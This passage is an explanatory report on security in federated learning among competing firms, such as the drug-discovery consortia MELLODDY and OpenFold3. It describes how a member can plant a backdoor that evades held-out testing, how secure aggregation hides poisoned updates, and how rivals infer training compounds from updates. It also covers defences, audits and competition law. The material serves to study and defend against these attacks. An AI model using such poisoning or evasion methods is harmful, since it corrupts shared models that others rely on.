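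Backdoors are much harder to find this way, because held-out records are ordinary records. In the earlier fraud example, one payment in 100,000 had the combination that sets off the backdoor, so A's 20,000 test payments have only an 18% chance of containing even one. In Mitra and colleagues' experiment, the model with the backdoor had an average error of 16.9 on ordinary engine data, compared with 16.6 for the model without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. When predicting whether an engine was about to fail, the backdoored model's combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.89 out of 1 to 0.09 when the trigger was present.

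Mitra and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the trigger present. They could do so because they had designed the trigger, but A would have to guess which trigger E chose.

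## Does encrypting the updates protect the shared model?

Encrypting the updates protects the contributors' data, but it does little to protect the shared model and can make poisoning easier. Filters, contribution scores and charges for disagreement all require the coordinator to read each firm's update, which the usual way of encrypting updates prevents. Firms still want the encryption because an update can reveal trade secrets.

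### What a rival can learn from an update

MELLODDY's designers worried that one company would learn which compounds another was studying. Oldenhof and colleagues give this risk the highest severity, because it could disclose a competitor's business strategy. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues did the underlying risk analysis in *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (2022). They divided public data on compounds among ten simulated companies and then attacked the training.

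Their best attack exploits the same weakness as in the simple text model, whose update shows which words a user typed. A compound's fingerprint has 32,000 positions, and on average fewer than 70 are filled. The trunk has a group of parameters for each position, which change only if a compound in the batch fills that position. To test for a particular compound, the attacker checks whether more than half the parameters changed at every position the compound fills. If so, the compound was probably in the batch. The attacker needs the compound's fingerprint but no training data.

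Oldenhof and colleagues, citing Pejo and colleagues, write that membership inference is more than 90% accurate on one company's update. In the paper by Pejo and colleagues, the attack was right 82% of the time on the combined batches of all ten companies, and the 93% figure is the estimated chance that at least one of two attacks succeeds. Accuracy above 90% on a single company's update is still plausible, because the attack should be easier when fewer compounds are mixed together.

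The 82% also comes from a test in which half the batches contained the compound. The attack never missed the compound, but it gave a false alarm for about 35% of the batches without it. If a rival tested 100 compounds and only one was in the batch, it would get about 36 alarms, 35 of them false. It could narrow these down by repeating the test in later passes through the data, since each compound appears in every pass.

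### How the masks cancel

Secure aggregation hides each update by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out when the coordinator sums the updates. Suppose firms A, B and C want to combine their changes to one parameter. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a mask, which one firm adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own.

| Firm | True update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number the firm sends |
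|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +7.30 | +4.10 | | 11.50 |
| B | 0.20 | −7.30 | | +2.60 | −4.50 |
| C | 0.05 | | −4.10 | −2.60 | −6.65 |
| Sum | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The coordinator learns only that the updates add up to 0.35. Real systems first round the updates to whole numbers and let totals wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the true one.

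If C's connection failed after A and B had sent their numbers, the coordinator would get 7.00 instead of 0.30. Versions designed for phones therefore let the remaining contributors reconstruct the missing masks. MELLODDY left this feature out because its security already required every company to stay connected.

MELLODDY also added a common mask, which all the companies knew and the coordinator did not. If A, B and C each add another 5.00, the coordinator's total is 15.35, and only the firms know to subtract 15.00. Owkin could therefore combine the companies' updates without seeing even the result. If one company had leaked the common mask to Owkin, the leak would have exposed the sum but no single update.

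### Why a few firms get less protection

Masking does not stop firms from subtracting their own updates from the sum. If A and B collude, they can subtract their 0.10 and 0.20 from the total of 0.35 to get C's update, 0.05. It takes two colluders to do this among three firms and four among five. In a federation of two, each firm can work out the other's update alone.

Smaller groups can still learn something. If A, B and C pool their updates in a federation of five, they can work out the sum of D's and E's updates. If they detect a compound in that sum, they know that D or E is studying it. They can guess which if only one of the two works on the relevant disease.

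When a firm leaves, an attacker can learn about its data without colluding with anyone, even under secure aggregation, by comparing the sums from before and after. Pejo and colleagues simulated ten companies training together for 30 passes through the data, after which one company left and the rest continued for another 30. In each pass, they tested for a compound that the departing company held. The attack detected it in 26 of the first 30 passes and in none of the last 30. The same comparison works when a firm joins, or when its computers fail for a few rounds. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a legal rule that companies may join or leave only in groups.

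A dishonest coordinator could create such gaps on purpose by leaving out some firms' updates. That would not work in MELLODDY, because the masks cancel only if every company's update is included, and otherwise the total is useless.

A test on medical data gives some idea of how much secure aggregation helps. Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026), in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, divided blood-cell measurements from 261 people, 162 of them with lupus, among simulated hospitals. Each hospital sent a compact summary of its patients' gene activity. The researchers measured how well an attacker could tell who was in the data by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person in the data above a random person outside it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.906 when the attacker saw each hospital's summary and 0.609 when it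 saw only the combined result, as under secure aggregation. The researchers calculated what the coordinator would see but did not run the encryption.

Leakage from the separate summaries was greater when hospitals were smaller, rising from an AUC of 0.61 with 130 people per hospital to 0.98 with 20. At 130 people, a hospital's own summary leaked no more than the combined result did. Size therefore protects a contributor too, but the protection depends on the number of records behind each message. A bank that sends one update after a pass through 200,000 records should leak less than a drug company that sends one after every small batch. Pejo and colleagues likewise found that larger batches made their attack less accurate.

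### What the sum and the finished model still reveal

The sum of the updates can reveal a lot even when no contributor leaves. In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) simulated rounds in which 60 to 90 contributors trained a model with only 210 parameters on census records. The attacker knew two updates that one contributor might have sent and had to tell from the sum which one was sent. Its false-alarm and miss rates could both be as low as about 0.5%.

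The other contributors' updates act as noise that hides the target's, but each additional parameter gives the attacker more information. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the protection is weak when a model has many more parameters than the federation has contributors. Pejo and colleagues describe a drug-discovery trunk with 192 million parameters, which ten companies would train. However, the test by Ngo and colleagues favoured the attacker, because the two candidate updates were the easiest pair to tell apart. A drug company would rarely know its rival's possible updates so exactly.

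Secure aggregation also gives no protection once training ends, because the contributors then hold the finished model. Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, attacked models using only their predictions. The attack identified 23 of the 859 training compounds of a model that predicts whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. It raised no false alarms, and guessing would have found about two. Of the 23, 21 belonged to the rarer class, which is often the most valuable in drug discovery. Models trained on larger sets of compounds leaked less.

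MELLODDY's companies could not attack each other in this way, because each kept its own head, so nobody else could obtain its predictions. But they shared the trunk, and when Pejo and colleagues attacked the finished trunk, they could tell 62% of the time whether a compound had been in anyone's training data.

### Adding noise, or sending less

Differential privacy limits all of these leaks by adding random noise during training. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Including any one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a tiny allowance, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

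Pejo and colleagues tested differential privacy on 295,750 public compounds held in one place, which is easier than a federation. Enough noise to bring ε down to 7.3 made the model useless, and the guarantee was still loose, since e^7.3 is about 1,500. A tenth of the noise did not harm the model, but ε was 184,365, which guarantees nothing. Hiding whether a whole company took part would require even more noise than hiding a compound. MELLODDY's designers therefore rejected the method.

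Averaging also removes less of the noise in a small federation, because it has fewer contributors. If each contributor adds the same amount, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.2 with five firms and about 32 with 1,000 phones.

Pejo and colleagues had more success when each company sent less of its update. The table shows the model's accuracy on its ordinary task and the accuracy of each attack. An attack with 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

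| What each company sends | Model | Attack on the updates | Attack on the finished trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 70.8% | 82.4% | 62.0% |
| Only changes above a set size | 73.4% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| The largest 20% of changes | 55.1% | 50.6% | 58.6% |
| A random 20%, the same for every company | 54.3% | 50.0% | 60.4% |

Leaving out the small changes removed most of the leakage and slightly improved the model. A single compound tends to cause only small changes, so those are the changes that reveal it. MELLODDY used a random subset of the changes to reduce traffic. Oldenhof and colleagues expected this to lower accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell by more than 16 points in the test on public data. None of these measures is guaranteed to stop a better attack.

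### Hiding updates also hides the cheat

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot stop a contributor from sending a harmful update.

In the earlier example, E sent an update of 4.50, while the other firms sent 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15. A coordinator that sees the five updates can pick out E's. With masks, it sees five random-looking numbers that add up to 5.00, so it can tell that something is wrong but not which firm is responsible. With MELLODDY's common mask, it doesn't even see the total. The firms do, but each of the other four knows only that it didn't cause the problem. To find the culprit, the firms would have to reveal their updates for that round, which is what the masks were meant to prevent. If E had sent 0.60 instead, the total would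 have been 1.10, and probably nobody would have noticed.

Masks also restrict the coordinator to adding, because they cancel only in a sum, so it can't use the median or Krum.

The coordinator also can't multiply a masked update by the firm's weight, because the masks would no longer cancel. Each firm therefore has to apply its own weight before adding its masks. E can then claim extra records or enlarge its update, and the coordinator can't detect either.

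The coordinator also cannot calculate contribution scores such as the Shapley value. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that companies could calculate their own scores, but each would then have to prove it had done so honestly.

The technology brief from the European Union recommends looking for statistical outliers among the updates to defend against poisoning. For confidentiality, it recommends secure aggregation, which never reveals the updates. Neither recommendation explains how a federation could follow both.

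MELLODDY's designers could accept this conflict because they had assumed that no company would poison the model. A federation that doubts this assumption needs a way to check updates without anyone reading them.

### Proofs that an update is within bounds

A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm show that a statement about a secret number is true without revealing the number. Firm E could send its masked update with a proof that no change in it exceeds 0.20, or that the update's overall magnitude is within some limit. The coordinator would reject an update containing the change of 4.50 without learning anything else about it.

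*Armadillo* (2025) combines secure aggregation with proofs of this kind. It also describes an earlier scheme, ACORN-detect, in which the coordinator can detect cheating but cannot guarantee that the round will produce a result. Phones that cheated at random could repeatedly halt training under such a scheme. A federation of five known firms could more easily stop and investigate, although a dishonest firm could still use the delay to do harm.

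In ACORN-detect, part of the coordinator's work grows with the number of contributors, but only by three cryptographic operations for each, or 15 for five firms. Most of the burden comes from the size of the model. In every round, each firm has to seal two lists of numbers, each as long as its update, and prove statements about them. For a trunk with 192 million parameters, that would be 384 million numbers per firm in each round, and MELLODDY's models needed at least 1,000 rounds. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking* reports that practical systems keep the proofs simple for this reason.

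Proofs that an update is under a size limit stop only crude attacks, since E can still send a false update just under it in every round. A stricter limit would also reject updates from honest firms with unusual customers. Some systems can prove more, such as that a firm carried out a training step correctly. But a firm that trains correctly on false records would also pass, and false records are enough to plant a backdoor or weaken a language model's refusals.

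### Filtering without reading

Several servers can also divide the coordinator's job so that none of them sees an update. Suppose D's update is 0.15. D splits it into three random-looking shares, 3.40, −5.10 and 1.85, and sends one to each server. Each server can add up the shares it receives from all the firms, and the servers then combine only the totals. With more elaborate exchanges, they can also multiply and compare hidden numbers, which is enough to run a robust rule.

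Comparing hidden numbers takes a lot of computation. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that a computation on hidden numbers must take as long as its worst case, because a shortcut would reveal something about the numbers. The median needs comparisons for every parameter, while Krum needs them only for the distances between whole updates, of which there are 10 with five firms and 4,950 with a hundred. A small federation has an advantage here. Several research systems run Krum-like rules on hidden updates.

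But Krum's result is a single firm's update. If the servers hide all five updates and then publish B's as the change to the model, everyone can examine it, though they may not know whose it is. The median has a milder form of the same problem, since with five firms each published value comes from one of them. Filters that average the remaining updates combine fewer of them, which makes each one easier to uncover. If a filter drops two of five firms, two colluders among the remaining three can subtract their own updates to find the third. And if it drops E in one round and accepts it in the next, others may be able to learn about E's update by comparing the rounds, as if E had left and come back. A secure system therefore has to hide which firms it rejected as well as what they sent.

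*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at the card company Visa, uses the same kind of computation to test each firm's update on other firms' private data. The servers learn how accurate the updated model is but see neither the update nor the test records. This score determines how much weight the update gets. Size limits cannot provide such a check, and *SLVR*, unlike the method that compares updates with trusted data, doesn't need a data set that everyone can see. It did up to 50% better than earlier systems on a standard set of small photographs, against an attacker that knew the defence and adapted to it.

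Choi and colleagues assume a large number of contributors, of whom perhaps 10% are dishonest, but one dishonest firm among five is 20%. If every other firm tests A's update, E supplies a quarter of the test results and can use false records to make A look bad. An honest firm with unusual customers may also score poorly on the other firms' data. A backdoor would probably pass these tests, because the other firms' records don't contain the trigger. Most of the servers must also be honest, and a dishonest one may still be able to halt the computation.

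Lesaignoux and colleagues solved a different part of the problem by building a system in which the coordinator proves that it followed the agreed filter. To keep the proofs manageable, they replaced the median and Krum with a simpler test of whether each update points in roughly the same direction as the total. They chose not to hide the updates from the coordinator because they considered combining this with the other two goals too much for one paper.

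The proofs took minutes. If each round's proof took five minutes, MELLODDY's 1,000 to 1,600 rounds would take an extra three and a half to five and a half days, on top of one and a half to eleven days of training. Larger models would take longer. The drug companies could probably accept a delay of days, but would be less willing to let Owkin or Apheris read every update.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. Firms A to E could agree on a filter, check the attestation, and send their updates encrypted so that only the environment can open them. The environment would apply the filter and release only the new shared model. The European Union brief lists this technique among its safeguards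 and notes that secure payment systems already use it. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR, a research system that uses it to combine robust aggregation with confidentiality.

The program inside the enclave works on unencrypted updates, so it can run the median, Krum or a contribution score without the overhead of comparing hidden values. It could also keep a record of each firm's updates and open it only if a majority of the firms agreed.

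In exchange, the firms have to trust the company that made the chip. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Some of these attacks need physical access to the machine, which a competitor may have in the consortia where the leading member is the coordinator, because the machine may be in its data centre. A neutral operator would reduce this risk. The hardware guarantees only that the agreed filter ran as written, so any false update that would pass the filter without encryption would pass it here too.

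## What do audits, contracts and law add?

Neither a filter nor a cryptographic proof can establish that firm E's records are true, but a federation of firms knows who its members are, so it can sign a contract with E, audit it, refuse to work with it again or sue it. It could do none of this with the anonymous owner of a phone that will probably take part only once. The European Union brief on federated learning adds that phone owners generally lack the expertise and resources that organisations can put into security.

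### When the threat of exclusion works

Suppose the federation expels any firm it catches cheating. E gains g by cheating in one project. The federation catches E with probability q, and E then pays a penalty F and loses V, the value to E of the later projects it would have joined. Cheating does not pay if

q · (F + V) ≥ g

Now suppose there is no penalty, and taking part honestly in a project is worth three times as much to E as the extra gain from cheating. After each project there is some chance that another will follow and that E will want to join it.

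| Chance of another project that E wants to join | Expected number of later projects | Chance of detection needed to deter E |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 100% |

If the chance of another project is below 25%, even certain detection is not enough on its own to deter cheating. In the last project V is zero, so only the contract's penalty can deter it. If the federation catches only one cheat in ten, the penalty has to be ten times what E gains from cheating.

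Drug companies have some reason to expect further joint projects, since three of the four members of AISB Bind had just finished the OpenFold3 project together. But for a company that already knows it will skip the next project, the contract is the only deterrent.

According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities, rivals need three things to coordinate: a common understanding, a way to monitor each other, and a way to punish anyone who deviates. The note is about cartels, but a federation needs the same things to get honest updates from its members. Monitoring is the hardest, especially when secure aggregation hides the updates.

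Punishing E is also difficult, because the other four firms lose a fifth of the training data if they expel it. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model of competing firms, four close rivals with equal data can earn more by sharing without the fifth firm than with it. They would therefore be willing to expel E, but they would also have a motive to accuse it falsely. Firms that barely compete have more to lose from expelling E and might only warn it.

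If A sues instead, it has to show that E's updates were false and how much A lost because of them. The loss is hard to prove, because nobody knows how good the model would have been without them. A contract can set the damages in advance, though courts in some countries refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the loss. It can also impose duties that are easier to check than honesty, such as using the agreed training program and keeping the training records for several years. If E exports its amounts in cents when the contract requires euros, it is in breach even if it meant no harm.

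### The controls in use

MELLODDY's members hired a security company, Cirosec, to audit the whole platform. According to Oldenhof and colleagues, each drug company's own security experts then reviewed the findings and the code, and all the partners signed off. After that, at least three drug companies had to review every code change before it went live, so two colluding companies could not have approved a harmful change by themselves.

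The platform also kept a record of what had run. Each company registered its data batch by batch, and a central component held non-confidential descriptions of the data and programs. These descriptions made it possible to check that nobody had altered the data or programs.

Each company kept its records in its own cloud account, which only its staff could access. Before uploading the records, it removed the chemical structures and the names of the assays and their targets. An intruder or an inspector would have found only chemical fingerprints and unnamed columns of results, so an inspector could hardly have told a false result from a true one.

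In the OpenFold3 project, Apheris let a company into a training cycle only after it had its computers ready, had tested its installation and had obtained its own security approvals. Late companies waited for the next cycle. The members agreed on which structures to include and how good they had to be. Each company then checked its own data, because central inspection "wasn't an option".

Apheris also attacks finished models to see whether they leak training data. Its description of these tests does not mention backdoors.

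| Control | Project | What it guards | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside security audit | MELLODDY | Data and model | Covers the software, not the records fed into it |
| Three companies review each code change | MELLODDY | Data and model | A company can still change its own records |
| Members join or leave only in groups | Proposed for MELLODDY | Data | Does nothing about false updates |
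| Separate cloud account for each company | MELLODDY | Data | Makes it harder for others to check a company's work |
| Entry only after technical and security checks | OpenFold3 | Data and model | Tests whether a company is ready, not whether it is honest |
| Agreed data specification | Both | Model | Each company checks its own data |
| Neutral coordinator | Both | Data and model | Does not stop a dishonest member |
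| Attacks on the finished model | AISB Network | Data | Looks for leaks, not for poisoning |
| Members own the weights | OpenFold3 | Model | Settles who may use the model, not whether it is sound |

None of these controls lets one company see another's raw data. Those that protect the model work best against mistakes. MELLODDY's companies, for example, prepared their data with the same software, which tested whether the measured values were plausible. Such a check would probably catch amounts mistakenly entered in cents, but a firm that invents records can make them plausible.

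### Could an auditor inspect the records?

Since nobody in a federation can compare the firms' records, the European Union brief calls for special procedures to check the quality of the data. The coordinator could ask each contributor for statistics about its data, or test how much its update improves the shared model. It could also measure how far the parameters move during a contributor's training, but according to the brief, a large movement may be a good sign when the contributors' data are similar and a bad sign when they differ. A dishonest firm can falsify its statistics, and the other two checks require the coordinator to see the updates.

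An outside auditor bound to secrecy could do more if the contract let them compare a random sample of E's records with the originals, such as laboratory notebooks or customers' bank statements. If 2% of E's 200,000 records are false, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If E has falsified only 200 records, or 0.1%, the same sample has a 14% chance of including one, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 records to reach 95%.

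The auditor also has to know that E trained on the records it shows. Registering each batch before training, as MELLODDY did, would help. The audit would still miss a firm that trains on true records and then enlarges its updates. It would also miss a firm that leaves out true records to pull the model towards its own customers, unless the auditor compared the training data with all the firm's records. Neither Oldenhof and colleagues nor Apheris describes an audit of members' records, and drug companies that will not show their results to each other may be reluctant to show them to anyone else.

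### Has a member ever poisoned a working federation?

Oldenhof and colleagues report no deliberate poisoning by a member of MELLODDY, and Apheris reports none in the OpenFold3 project. The European Union brief describes poisoning and cites research on defences, but gives no case from a working federation. The problems these sources do report are ordinary. For instance, in tests before the OpenFold3 training, a software fault used up more of the coordinator's memory each round until the operating system stopped the program. During early runs, some companies' networks were much slower than others'.

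The lack of known cheating is weak evidence that members are honest. MELLODDY and the OpenFold3 project had 15 places for drug companies between them. Even if one company in ten were willing to cheat, there would be about a 21% chance that none of the 15 did. If it were one in fifty, the chance would be 74%. These figures assume that someone would have caught every cheat.

In MELLODDY nobody was looking for false updates, and secure aggregation would have hidden them. The published accounts also come mostly from the organisations that built or ran the platforms. A federation that caught a member sending false updates would have good reason to settle the matter privately, since publicity would cast doubt on its model and might discourage firms from joining the next project.

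### European competition law

Competition law also restricts honest members, because it limits what rivals may tell each other. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note submitted to the OECD, explains how Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to these exchanges. The article prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" (looser forms of coordination) that restrict competition. The Commission worries that exchanging information may help rivals collude or put firms outside the exchange at a disadvantage. The rules cover data pools as well as conversations between managers.

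Sharing information creates legal risk mainly when it reduces a firm's uncertainty about what its competitors will do. Prices, costs, capacity and plans to enter a market all count, while technical matters that concern a whole industry generally do not. A shared model of how molecules bind to proteins should therefore be fairly safe. But a company that learned from an update which compound a rival was studying would know something about the rival's plans, so secure aggregation reduces the legal risk as well as protecting trade secrets.

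Combined data are less sensitive than individual firms' data, but they can still be harmful. According to the European note, they can help firms to collude in a market with a few large, stable sellers. The OECD note reports recent economic research showing that such data matter when firms can use them to infer what their rivals are doing. In a federation of five, each firm can subtract its own contribution from the total to get the sum of only four others.

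The members could also use a federation against their customers. Suppose A to E train a model that predicts the highest price each customer will accept. No firm sees another's prices, but all five set theirs with the same model. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) warns that customers can pay more when competitors use similar algorithms to set personal prices. The European Union note treats a common algorithm much like a go-between that passes information between rivals. Firms cannot escape liability by saying that the algorithm chose the price. The go-between may be liable too, even if it sells nothing in that market, so a neutral coordinator would have a reason to refuse such a project.

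European law can also apply to a secret pact between D and E to damage the shared model. Authorities do not need a written agreement to prove a concerted practice. They can rely on objective and consistent circumstantial evidence, or on parallel behaviour that has no other plausible explanation. If D and E agreed everything in one conversation before training began, their matching false updates might be enough evidence, provided someone could see them. Article 101 does not apply if E acts alone, because it concerns coordination between firms.

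The Commission's 2022 decision on Insurance Ireland concerned a pool of car insurance claims that helped insurers detect fraud. Its members had 98% of the market. The European note cites the case as an example of an exchange that can disadvantage outsiders. Five big banks with a shared fraud model could disadvantage a smaller bank in the same way. If a federation covers most of a market, expelling E may also raise a competition problem. A contract that states in advance what evidence justifies expulsion would reduce that risk.

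### American competition law

American courts judge most joint ventures between rivals by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm, but treat plain price-fixing as illegal in itself. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on how they analysed such ventures, but they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 the FTC announced that the agencies were asking the public what new guidance should cover, with data sharing and algorithmic pricing as possible topics. The comment period ended in April, and the agencies had not issued a replacement by early December.

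A federation could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a planned venture. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about a different kind of cooperation, in which AI companies agree to slow down new releases for safety. Most of the panel opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance, and some suggested business review letters. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A federation whose security checklist kept out a smaller rival could face the same suspicion.

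The closest American case to a shared pricing model involves RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, the Justice Department claims that landlords shared sensitive data to train the pricing model. In a 2025 announcement listed by the OECD, the department required RealPage to end the data sharing and the alignment of prices among competitors. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and that a federal court let a group of states continue their own case.

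The landlords gave RealPage their data, whereas members of a federation would send only model updates. That might weaken the complaint about sharing information, but not the one about aligned prices. The law firm also quotes a Justice Department official who advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools. Members of a federation could not fully follow that advice, because each knows only its own data.

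### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). In federated learning research, "model poisoning" means sending false updates, which do not clearly match either description. Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that describes an intruder better than a member authorised to send updates.

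These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

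Even then, many federations of competitors will be unaffected. The Act classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so the fraud model of firms A to E would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. It also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which may include those of MELLODDY and the AISB Network. The separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 but require cybersecurity measures only for the most powerful ones.

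If the five firms were banks training a credit-scoring model, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027. A bank that used the model under its own name would probably have to show how it guards against poisoned training data, even though it could not inspect the four fifths of the data that belong to its competitors.
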